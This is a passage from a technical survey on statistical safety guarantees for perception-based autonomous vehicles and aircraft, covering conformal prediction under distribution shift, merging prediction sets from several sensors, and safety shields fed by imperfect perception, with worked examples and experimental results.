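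Each added condition also leaves fewer images for estimating each error rate. The taxiing model has 15 combinations of position and heading. If engineers also distinguished light from dark, wet from dry, a clean lens from a dirty one and new markings from worn ones, they would have 240 combinations, with an average of 46 images each. Even with no errors in 46 independent images, the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

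### Checking the model against new data

A perception abstraction may also stop being accurate when the system moves to a new environment. To test for this, Peper and colleagues first build a model with a range for each error rate, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do. They then collect runs in the new environment, count the network's estimates in each state, and use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that the state's new error rates lie within the old ranges. The median of these probabilities across all states is their confidence that the model still applies.

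The resulting guarantee has two parts, a confidence that the model fits and a minimum probability that the system is safe if it does. Peper and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. With new data from the original environment, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large constant bias in the estimates, the confidence was zero, and the agent reached the target in at most 51% of runs. They left out smaller biases because they could not establish whether the original model still covered them. The experiment shows that the test detects large changes, but not how it performs on small ones.

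The median can hide dangerous states. If the model fits 60% of states well and the other 40% not at all, the median still looks good, even if the 40% include every state close to an obstacle. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest value depended too much on states with little data. They suggest focusing future checks on the states that contribute most to the verified probability.

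The test also ignores the order of the frames. Ten isolated misses and ten misses in a row add the same amount to the counts, so a model that assumes errors are independent from frame to frame can pass even if the network never detects certain obstacles. The data used to build the model could not have revealed the problem either. Peper and colleagues' second experiment simulates a car climbing a hill, and they collected 100 images with the car placed in each state. These images suit confidence intervals, which need independent images, but they do not form sequences.

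Testers with recordings of whole approaches could check for persistence by counting how often one miss follows another. For example, a network might miss 1% of frames across 1,000 approaches of ten frames each. Testers should then expect about one pair of consecutive misses if misses are independent between frames, but about 90 if they all come from 1% of obstacles that the network never detects.

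Rarer causes are much harder to find this way. If the network never detects 1 obstacle in 10,000, and its other misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten frames is about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻²⁰. But there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 recorded approaches include no such obstacle. Testers would need about 30,000 approaches to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

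## When does conformal prediction's coverage hold for perception?

*Conformal prediction* handles a network's errors without a table of error rates. It uses held-out data to turn the network's outputs into *prediction sets*, which contain the true value with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. For example, the software reports that an obstacle is between 38 and 42 metres away, with a coverage of 80%, instead of reporting a single distance of 40 metres. A safety rule, or a shield of the kind described in the next section, can then treat the obstacle as within braking distance if any distance in the set is.

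Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the network, but it requires the calibration data and the new data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one fixed source are always exchangeable, but samples taken in sunshine are usually not exchangeable with samples taken in fog.

### The split conformal algorithm

The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, gets its name from splitting the labelled data into one part for training the network and another for calibration. It has five steps:

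1. Choose a *score* that measures how wrong the network is on one example. For distances, this can be the size of the error in metres.
2. Compute the scores of all n calibration examples and sort them.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Take the kth smallest score as the threshold q. If k is greater than n, q is infinite.
5. For each new image, include every value whose score would be at most q. For distances, this is the network's estimate plus or minus q.

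Suppose ten calibration images give errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.7 metres, and engineers want 80% coverage. Then k = ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9, and the ninth smallest error is 2.0 metres. An estimate of 40 metres becomes the set from 38 to 42 metres.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Add the new image's error to the ten calibration errors. If all eleven are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11. It is at most q if its rank is 9 or lower, which has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. In general, ignoring ties,

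P(new score ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This is why the formula for k contains n + 1 instead of n. Eight of the ten calibration errors are no larger than 1.5 metres, but a threshold of 1.5 metres would cover a new error only 8 times in 11, or 73%.

The argument doesn't depend on how the network works. A poor network makes larger errors on the calibration data and therefore gets wider sets. But a network that overlooks an obstacle gives no estimate to build a set around. Engineers have to count such a miss as an infinite error, so if the network misses more than 5% of obstacles, the threshold for 95% coverage will normally be infinite too.

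High coverage also needs a lot of data. The threshold is finite only if the number of calibration examples, n, is at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for 95% coverage but 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million. The coverage targets in the experiments below are 90% or 95%, far below what a car needs.

The guarantee also does not apply to each calibration set separately. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai explain in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) that the coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution, so it may be above or below the target. With ten independent examples and a target of 80%, about one calibration set in twenty gives less than 60% coverage. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, most give between 88% and 92%.

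### Average coverage and coverage in fog

The guarantee concerns *marginal coverage*, the average over all conditions in the data. *Conditional coverage*, the coverage within one condition such as fog, can be much lower. Suppose that the prediction sets have 95% coverage overall and 96% in clear weather, and that fog makes up 2% of the data. The coverage c in fog then satisfies

0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × c = 0.95,

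so c is only 46%. If coverage in clear weather were 97%, the sets could miss the true distance in every foggy image and still average 95%.

Engineers can calibrate separately for fog. They need at least 19 foggy images for 95% coverage, which means collecting about 950 images if 2% are foggy. The car must also recognise fog while driving to use the right threshold, and a monitor that relies on the same camera may miss it. Even when the car recognises fog, the coverage is an average over light and dense fog.

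Dividing the data more finely cannot fully solve the problem, because without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input and still produce useful prediction sets. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) links this limit to the difficulty of guaranteeing coverage when conditions change.

### From one frame to a whole approach

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage for one new example, but a car approaching an obstacle processes many frames. When each of 90 frames has 95% coverage, the probability that all 90 prediction sets contain the truth is 95% if the misses always happen together and about 1% if they are independent. Other kinds of dependence can reduce this probability to zero.

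If each of the 90 frames has a miss rate of at most α/90, the union bound guarantees 1 − α coverage for the whole approach, however the misses depend on one another. For 95% coverage, the limit is 0.056% per frame, which requires at least 1,799 calibration runs and usually produces very wide sets.

A better method is to score each run by its largest error in any frame, then compute the threshold from these scores in the usual way. Exchangeability then has to hold only between runs, so an error can persist for all 90 frames of a run without violating it.

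Runs can share causes too. Suppose engineers record 1,000 runs on 20 days and want a guarantee for a run on a new day. Runs from the same day share weather and light, so they are not exchangeable with a run from another day. Taking one run from each day would solve this, but it leaves 20 scores, barely enough for 95% coverage. As with the effective sample size of correlated frames, the number of days matters more than the number of runs.

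A single threshold for a whole run is also looser than necessary in places where the network is accurate, if it is poor in others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* therefore divides the possible states into regions. A run's score for each region is the network's largest error while the run is in that region. Each region i gets its own miss rate αᵢ, and these rates add up to α, so by the union bound the probability of a miss anywhere in the run is at most α.

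The paper tests this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from blurred images. It uses 2,000 runs to choose the regions and set the bounds, and another 2,000 to test them. With seven regions, the ranges of positions that the verifier could not rule out were 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied by time instead of by state. The target coverage was 95%, and the seven regions reached 95.2%, compared with 94.2% for those time-based bounds. But verification took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two regions the ranges were larger than with any of the time-based bounds.

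On a model of a small racing car with lidar, the verifier could prove that the car stayed 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 using the time-based bounds.

The paper presents the blur as a test of changed conditions, but the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs, so it was new only to the network. The conformal method still needs calibration runs with the same controller and conditions as the final system. Dividing the states by position also leaves each bound as an average over weather.

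### When conditions change after calibration

Suppose now that a car calibrated where fog makes up 2% of driving moves to a coast where it makes up 20%. If coverage remains 96% in clear weather and 46% in fog, the average falls from 95% to

0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.46 = 86%.

*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for this by weighting each calibration example by its probability in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. A foggy image gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and a clear one gets 0.80/0.98 = 0.82. The threshold is the score below which 95% of the total weight lies, after a small correction for the new example. In a set of 1,000 calibration images, only 20 show fog, but each of those has about 1% of the total weight.

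*Multi-source conformal prediction* notes that coverage is exact only if engineers know the true value of this probability ratio. The fog example needs just two numbers, but in general the ratio is a function of the whole image and has to be estimated. The method also assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of images changes but the relation between image and truth does not. This assumption can fail if a grey image that usually meant an empty road during calibration now often hides a queue of cars. Weighting also cannot correct for a condition that is absent from the calibration data.

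*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't need to know the shift in advance. After each prediction, the software checks whether the set contained the truth, and updates the miss rate it uses for the next set:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers αₜ, so the next set tends to be wider. The guarantee is that the long-run share of misses approaches α. An average of 95% over a 100-minute drive would still allow the sets to be wrong throughout five minutes of fog. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, make the same objection, that a guarantee about averages over time does not ensure safety at each moment.

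Adaptation can also be too slow. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.005, the method can miss 11 times in a row before the set includes every possible distance. The car in the earlier ten-frame example would crash before then.

The larger problem for perception is that the software needs the true value soon after each prediction. This is feasible when it predicts where a pedestrian will walk, because it can observe the pedestrian a few seconds later. It is much harder when the software predicts whether a pedestrian is present.

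Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, avoid the need for labels by adjusting their safety-prediction network when they detect a shift in its input images. This reduced false positives in tests on simulated and physical systems. But the adjustment changes the network's errors, so scores computed beforehand no longer describe them.

*Robust conformal prediction* instead allows for every shift up to a given size. Engineers must supply a bound r on the distance between the old and new distributions of scores, and the method raises the threshold accordingly. If r limits the increase in any score to 1 metre, adding 1 metre to the threshold is enough.

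Other measures of the distance between distributions can make the prediction sets useless. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions. In the coastal example it is at least 9%, because coverage falls by 9 percentage points. A method that uses only this distance would have to aim for at least 95% + 9% = 104% coverage to guarantee 95%, so its sets would have to include every possible value.

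Rahaman and colleagues reduce the distance by generating calibration data for the current conditions. They measure an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, and use a generative model to produce matching error scores. Robust conformal prediction then only has to allow for the difference between the generated scores and the real ones. They estimate this difference from test data or from a mathematical bound on the model's error, and acknowledge that nobody can determine r without prior knowledge.

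The experiment simulated a car and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. Across ten environments, the obstacles' motion differed increasingly from the original data. Both robust versions reached the 90% coverage target in all ten, with almost no collisions. A planner calibrated once on the original data often collided if it planned its route only at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even when coverage was poor.

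This result is encouraging, but the errors were in predicting where obstacles would go, not in detecting them. The generative model had also been trained on five of the ten environments, and most of the others lay between those five. When a car enters smoke for the first time, its model has no similar environments to interpolate from.

### When the controller changes the data

The car's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. Suppose engineers measure distance errors while a car follows other vehicles at 20 metres, and give the controller a safety margin based on those errors. The car then stays 40 metres behind, where vehicles look smaller and the distance errors are larger. Recalibrating at 40 metres gives a larger margin, which makes the car drop back further, and so on.

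*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the error is in a model of motion instead of in perception. A system is safe as long as a quantity x is at least zero, but its model has the effect of the controls backwards, so a command that the model predicts will raise x lowers it. During calibration, a constant command of −0.3 makes x grow, and every run is safe. The 90% threshold for the model's error is 1.34. A controller that allows for an error of this size then issues a strong positive command to keep x away from zero, which drives x below zero from every starting point. The error exceeds the threshold in every run, even though the threshold was correct for the calibration runs.

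One solution is to finish the controller first and certify it afterwards. Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide when a system should switch from its ordinary controller to a learned safe one, and acknowledge that switching may violate exchangeability. They therefore fix the switching rule, collect new runs with it and use the smallest safety margin in each run as that run's score. If 999 such runs all stay safe, there is a 99.9% probability that the next run's score will be at least as high as the lowest among them. The new runs must start from the same distribution of states as the deployed system, and any later change to the controller requires another set of runs.

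If the controller has to keep improving, engineers can recalibrate after each change and add an allowance for the next one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, require

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|,

where q is the threshold from the latest runs and κ limits how much the errors can grow per unit of change in the margin. In a test with simulated quadcopters, the margin began at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The smallest margin that satisfies the rule is 3.82 metres, because 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) = 3.82. After several more rounds it settled at about 1 metre.

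The table compares this method with simpler ones on two tests. A pedestrian moves away from an approaching car in the 2025 paper's test, and a vehicle crosses a maze of 17 obstacles in the 2026 paper's test. The target was 90% coverage in both.

| Result | Calibrate once | Recalibrate, no allowance | Recalibrate with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian: coverage | Near 0% | Near 0% at first, then recovered | On target |
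| Maze: coverage | 66.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Maze: runs that stayed safe | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the maze, every run was safe, even with the method whose bounds failed a third of the time. Coverage is enough to prove safety, but safety is possible without it, so a test without collisions is weak evidence that the coverage guarantee holds. The allowance also made the bounds more conservative than necessary, with 99.8% coverage instead of 90%.

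κ is hard to find. It depends on how much the controller changes when the margin changes, and how much the errors change when the controller does. The 2026 paper derives a bound for the second effect, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. Engineers can estimate this effect from data instead, but the result is then less certain. The proof that the margin settles requires κ below one third, so it does not cover the quadcopter test, although the margin settled there anyway.

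A useful κ may not exist for a camera. The proofs assume that a small change in the controller causes a proportionally small change in the errors, but a slight turn of the car can bring the sun into view, and the glare can hide an obstacle completely.

### Combining prediction sets from several sensors

Suppose a camera places an obstacle between 38 and 44 metres away, a lidar between 40 and 43, and a radar between 42 and 47. A *majority vote* keeps every distance that lies in more than half of these sets, here 40 to 44 metres. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, analyse how reliable the combined set is when nobody knows how the sensors' errors are related.

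If each of K sets misses the truth with probability at most α, the expected number of misses is at most αK, whatever the dependence. The vote can fail only if at least K/2 sets miss. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average,

P(vote misses) ≤ αK / (K/2) = 2α.

For an odd number of sets, the bound improves to 2αK/(K + 1), because at least (K + 1)/2 sets must miss. The table shows these results for three sensors, each with exactly 95% coverage.

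| Which distances to keep | Guaranteed under any dependence | If misses are independent | If all sets are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| In at least one set | 95% | 99.99% | 95% |
| In at least two sets | 92.5% | 99.3% | 95% |
| In all three sets | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |

Without evidence about how the sensors' errors depend on each other, a majority vote among three sensors has a weaker guarantee than any one of them. In the worst case, exactly two sensors miss whenever any do. If each of the three pairs misses together 2.5% of the time, each sensor misses 5% of the time, but the vote fails 7.5% of the time. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for the vote would require about 96.7% coverage from each sensor.

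Gasparin and Ramdas prove that the majority vote's set is at most twice the average size of the original sets, and for intervals it is never larger than the largest of them. Keeping every distance that appears in at least one set preserves the 95% guarantee, but in the example the combined set would run from 38 to 47 metres. With two sensors, the majority vote keeps only the distances in both sets, and its guarantee is 90%.

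These figures are averages too. If each of the three sets has only 46% coverage in fog, the vote's guaranteed coverage there is 19%.

Engineers can also divide the permitted miss rate among the sensors in advance and keep only the distances that appear in every sensor's prediction set. With miss rates of 1% for the camera, 1% for the radar and 3% for the lidar, the union bound guarantees at least 95% coverage, however the sensors' errors are correlated. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) describes a way to choose this division to make the final set as small as possible.

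*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) warns that picking the smallest of the three sensors' sets after seeing them all can invalidate the coverage guarantee, and proposes a selection method that preserves it. If each set has 95% coverage, the coverage of the smallest could be as low as 85%, for example if a sensor's set is unusually narrow whenever it is wrong.

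Merging rules are most useful when engineers have only the finished prediction sets, perhaps because different suppliers built the sensors and do not share their data. If engineers have recordings in which all the sensors ran together, they can calibrate the combined estimate directly. The scores then include the effects of shared failures, so engineers do not have to assume the worst possible dependence between sensors. But a failure that affects all the sensors in 1% of runs may barely change a 95% threshold, because the method allows 5% of runs to exceed it.

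## What does a shield still guarantee when its inputs can be wrong?

A shield blocks any action it cannot verify as safe. The first shields checked actions against the true state, but a shield that relies on a camera has to use something less certain, such as a prediction set, a probability for each state, or a list of facts that are probably true. Each of these weakens the original guarantee in a different way.

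### The bound with perfect perception

Scarbro and colleagues prove what a shield guarantees when perception is perfect. For each state s and action a, engineers compute a risk σ(s, a). This is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps that any policy could achieve after taking that action. The shield allows the action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a limit the engineers choose. If the system starts in a state with at least one allowed action, and never reaches a safe state without one, then

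Pr(unsafe state within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

for every policy that obeys the shield. With λ at 1%, the bound is 26% after 30 steps and 95% after 300. It rises so quickly because a policy may take a permitted risk at every step, which is the weakness that Heck and colleagues found in common probabilistic shields. No better general bound exists. If a system's only action causes a crash with probability λ, its failure probability is exactly 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

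Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. They always allowed at least one action, but they gave no overall guarantee, because even the safest action might be very dangerous. A fixed limit makes the guarantee possible, but it can leave the system in a *stuck* state, where the shield blocks every action.

A shield can run out of acceptable actions even with perfect perception. Suppose an aircraft that cannot stop is taxiing towards a dead end 20 steps away, and its shield computes risk only five steps ahead. The computed risk is zero at first, so the shield lets the aircraft continue. Once the dead end is within five steps, every action exceeds the risk limit. Scarbro and colleagues show that the probability of getting stuck like this can be arbitrarily close to 1, so they have to assume in their proof that it never happens.

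### Allowing only what is safe for every state in the set

Scarbro and colleagues' *conformal shield* replaces the true state with a conformal prediction set. It allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield would allow it in every state in the set. If the set contains the true state, any action the shield allows is within the risk limit for that state.

The shield has no safe action to choose when the states in the set require different actions. In the taxiing model, the aircraft keeps moving forward even when it turns. Suppose the network places the aircraft at the far left of the taxiway with high confidence but leaves its heading uncertain. If the aircraft is pointing left, only a right turn keeps it on the taxiway. If it is already pointing right, another right turn exceeds the heading limit, so no action is safe in both cases.

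The network produces separate sets for position and heading. If each has 95% coverage, the union bound guarantees only 90% coverage for the two together.

Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove a local guarantee, that each action the shield allows has a risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate of the prediction sets. Even this would be an optimistic statement, because σ assumes perfect perception from the next step onwards. They could not prove it, because the calibration data would have to come from the same distribution as the states that the shielded aircraft visits. They describe their calibration data as coming from an unshielded aircraft that chooses actions at random, and a shield leads the aircraft to different states. (In the case study, they actually placed a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway, which does not match the shielded aircraft's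 states either.)

They suggest building a shield, collecting new data with it, recalibrating and repeating. They leave both this procedure and any bound for a whole run to future work. Even a proven local guarantee would hold only on average over all conditions.

The test used 5,500 simulated images, 825 of them for calibration. A model checker then computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failure less likely but also made the prediction sets larger, so the aircraft got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, it completed more runs than an aircraft whose shield relied on the network's single best estimate, but at higher coverage it completed fewer. The threshold for 99.5% coverage depends on very little data, since it is the fourth-largest of 825 calibration scores. The model checker drew a new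 prediction set at every step, so these results do not include errors that persist from one step to the next.

### Tracking every belief that fits the error rates

A prediction set does not record how probable each state is or what earlier images showed. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses both kinds of information. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the controller receives observations instead of the true state. From these observations it computes a *belief*, the probability of each state given everything observed so far.

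After an action a and a network output o, the controller updates its belief b in two steps:

- prediction: y(s′) = sum over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)
- correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) × y(s′) / (sum over all states x of Z(o | x) × y(x))

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the system from s to s′, and Z(o | s′) is the probability that the network reports o in state s′. Engineers estimate Z from a confusion matrix. Because the data are limited, Scarbro and Mangal replace each estimate with a confidence interval. Different values within the intervals lead to different beliefs, so their *interval shield* tracks a range for the probability of each state. It allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield would allow it with probability at least β under the worst belief in those ranges.

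They illustrate the update with two states, which could stand for "lane clear" and "lane blocked". Suppose the probability that the lane is clear is between 40% and 60%, and the network now reports "clear". It gives this report 70% to 90% of the time when the lane is clear, and 20% to 40% of the time when it is blocked. The new probability that the lane is clear is at least

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

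and at most

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 87%.

If driving on is safe only when the lane is clear, a shield with β = 60% blocks it. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 73% and allow it.

Scarbro and Mangal then prove a bound for a run of H steps. Let γ be the minimum probability that the system stays in its safe set after an action that the perfect-perception shield allows. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, then

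Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ.

With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.36. For a car that chooses an action 20 times a second, that is one second of driving. Raising the guarantee to 0.99 over the same 20 steps would require β = 0.9995.

The bound multiplies probabilities without assuming that failures at different steps are independent. The shield applies its condition after every possible history, so each step preserves safety with probability at least βγ, whatever happened before. An average guarantee is weaker. If engineers know only that 5% of actions are unsafe at each of 20 steps, the union bound on the probability of any unsafe action is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

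### When the same error lasts for several frames

Scarbro and Mangal let the error rates change at every step, as long as they stay within the intervals, so the guarantee tolerates some dependence between errors. In the lane example, a shadow could raise the rate of false "clear" reports from 20% to 40% for several frames without invalidating the guarantee. In the taxiing test, allowing for changing rates lowered the shield's computed probability that an action was safe by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

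However, the rate has to stay within its interval even given all earlier reports, and a persistent error violates this condition. Suppose the network reports "clear" six times in a row while the car waits. The shield treats each report as new evidence, so the lowest probability that the lane is clear rises from 54% after the first report to 67%, 78%, 86%, 92% and finally 95%. A shield with β = 95% then lets the car go.

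If the network gives the same answer in all six frames, whether right or wrong, the last five reports add no information. The probability that the lane is clear could still be only 54%, so the shield would allow an action with a 46% chance of being unsafe. The confusion matrix would not show this because it counts single frames.

More data would not help, for the same reason as in Cleaveland and colleagues' verification method. To allow for obstacles that the network never detects, the interval for the probability of a false "clear" would have to extend to 100%. A "clear" report would then never raise the lower bound on the probability that the lane is clear, and the shield would keep the car waiting.

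The method works better for causes that affect several sensors in the same frame. Engineers can treat the camera's and radar's reports as one combined observation, so the measured rates include joint misses. Even if testers have never recorded a joint miss, the interval for its rate has an upper limit above zero, so the shield does not treat it as impossible. The guarantee fails if engineers instead multiply separate rates for the two sensors and the sensors' errors share a cause.

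### How often the shields fail or get stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields in simulation, with 200 runs per setting. One test used the taxiing system with TaxiNet's measured error rates, and another used a robot on a seven-by-seven grid with obstacles. The grid has 50 states but only three observations, so each observation leaves many states possible. A learned controller proposed the actions. If the shield rejected one, a random allowed action replaced it. If the shield allowed no action, the run ended and was counted as stuck.

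The table shows each shield's results at the setting where it had the fewest failures. The sampled version of the interval shield is faster because it tracks 500 possible beliefs instead of a full range, but it has no proof. The single-belief shield uses the best estimate of each error rate. The last shield, by Carr and colleagues, ignores probabilities and records only which states are possible.

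| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: completed | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck | Grid: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Interval, sampled | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8.5% | 86% | 5.5% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Possible states only | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

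The last two shields had the lowest failure rates because they stopped almost every run. The few runs they did not stop all failed. In the taxiing test, the interval shield failed in 32% of the runs that did not get stuck, compared with 42% for the single-belief shield.

Carr and colleagues' shield uses no error rates, so persistent errors cannot invalidate its guarantee, provided that its list of possible observations for each state is complete. Failure rates do not show this advantage. But for the taxiing system, the shield found no strategy that was safe in every state consistent with the observations, so it blocked nearly everything.

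The interval shield did better than its proven bound. With β = 0.95, the bound was 36% for taxiing and 28% for the grid, while 66% and 94% of runs avoided failure, counting runs that got stuck as avoiding it. The tests did not include persistent errors, though, because each run used fixed error rates from within the intervals and drew each observation separately. The same was true of a harsher version that used an optimiser to choose the rates that caused the most failures.

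The interval shield is also slow. It took an average of 83 milliseconds per step in the taxiing test, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. A car that chooses an action 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds for each choice.

On the simulated images from the earlier conformal study, much of the difference between the shields lay in how readily they stopped. At 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95% coverage, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%, and the single-belief shield failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%.

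### Two predicates from one image

The conformal and interval shields treat the state as one entry in a list. Safety rules often combine several predicates, and each predicate doubles the list, so ten predicates give 1,024 combinations. If the predicates are independent, ten probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every combination.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra et al., 2023) uses a network to estimate the probability of each predicate and a logic program that treats these estimates as independent facts. In the paper's example, the network gives an 80% probability of an obstacle ahead, and a rule sets the probability of a crash at 90% if the agent accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

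Their *probabilistic logic shield* does not block actions outright. It changes how often the policy chooses each one:

new probability of a = old probability of a × P(safe | a) / P(safe under the old policy).

Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and braking is always safe. The old policy is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 64%, so the new probability of accelerating is 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64 = 22%.

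Yang and colleagues prove that, under the program's own probabilities, the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. The shield avoids getting stuck unless every action the policy might choose is certain to be unsafe, but nothing limits the remaining risk. If the car faces the same choice in ten successive frames, it has a 92% probability of accelerating at least once.

Tests on three simple games used networks with over 99% accuracy as sensors. Agents with this shield committed 24.5% fewer safety violations during training than agents whose shield rounded each sensor reading to true or false. In one game, a car-racing simulation, the rounding shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because its predicates did not describe the car's momentum. The tests do not show how much the independence assumption itself affected safety.

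An example shows what the assumption can do. Suppose a dark shape stretches across both lanes ahead. It is either a shadow or a fallen tree, and the probability of a tree is 10%. The network correctly reports a 10% probability that the left lane is blocked and a 10% probability that the right lane is blocked. The logic program combines them as follows:

| Statement | Computed as independent | Correct |
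|---|---|---|
| Both lanes are blocked | 1% | 10% |
| At least one lane is blocked | 19% | 10% |

The shield underestimates the risk by a factor of ten if the car needs only one clear lane to get past, and overestimates it if the car needs both. Conditional independence given the image is a much stronger assumption than it sounds, because the two predicates are still dependent when the remaining uncertainty is about a single object.

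### Can networks learn around the independence assumption?

Assuming independence can also affect how a network learns. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) studies *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules. In its example, a network classifies an image of a traffic light, and a rule says that red and green cannot both be on. If the image is unclear, the network should be able to output that one of them is on, with a 50% probability for each. A model that treats the two lights as independent cannot do this without giving a 25% probability to both being on, which the rule forbids.

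When training penalises the network for breaking the rule, it can eliminate the penalty only if

P(red) × P(green) = 0,

so it has to become certain that one particular light is off. Van Krieken and colleagues prove the general result. An independent model satisfies a rule completely only if it is certain about enough predicates to guarantee the rule by themselves. A shield that relied on such a network could receive "the light is not red" with complete confidence from an image that did not settle the question.

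Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute that independence causes this overconfidence. They point out that the analysis covers only the case where every training example obeys the rule. They repeated the traffic-light problem using handwritten ones and zeros to represent lights that were on or off, and included examples that broke the rule. The networks learned to read each light almost perfectly, although the training labels indicated only whether the rule held. The overconfidence returned without the rule-breaking examples.

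In reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) used a problem in which the labels don't determine which digit is which. The networks were trained on pairs of handwritten ones and zeros, labelled only by whether the two digits differed. Reading every one as a zero and every zero as a one gives the same labels. All 20 networks that treated the digits as independent learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them had swapped the digits with high confidence. A network that assigned a probability to each combination of digits could instead give both possible readings 50%.

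Both experiments are convincing for the problems they tested. Good training examples can prevent overconfidence when they contain enough information to identify each predicate, but not when the labels fit several interpretations equally well. Most importantly for a shield, the 2025 paper points out that when something blocks part of a car's view, the correct probabilities may not be independent, in which case no amount of training lets a model that assumes independence represent them.

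Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that programmers can write dependence into the logic program. For the dark shape, a programmer could add the fact "there is a fallen tree", with a probability of 10%, and a rule that a tree blocks both lanes. The program would then compute the correct 10% risk. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that extra facts can represent any dependence, but note that standard benchmark programs do not include them. The remedy also requires that someone anticipate the shared cause and that a network be able to estimate its probability.

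### When stopping is dangerous

When a shield blocks every action, the vehicle still has to do something. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, going straight, stopping or alerting a human operator, but do not study how to choose among them. Another image helps only if the cause of the uncertainty is gone, and an operator may need more time than the vehicle has.

Stopping has its own risks, even though it seems the natural choice for a car. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in even greater danger. An aircraft can stop on a taxiway but not in flight. The Zoox robotaxi described earlier stopped inside an active fire scene. If braking is one of the actions a shield checks, a stuck state means that the shield could not show braking to be safe either.

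The simulations count a stuck run as neither a failure nor a success. If a fraction h of stops led to an accident, the total accident rate would be

failure rate + h × stuck rate.

The more cautious shield is then safer only if h is small enough. The table compares pairs of shields from Scarbro and Mangal's tests. In the refuelling test, a robot has to avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel, but it cannot directly observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

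| Test | More cautious shield | Less cautious shield | Cautious shield is safer if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, simulated images | Conformal: 12.5% failed, 85.5% stuck | Single belief: 47% failed, 15% stuck | 49% |
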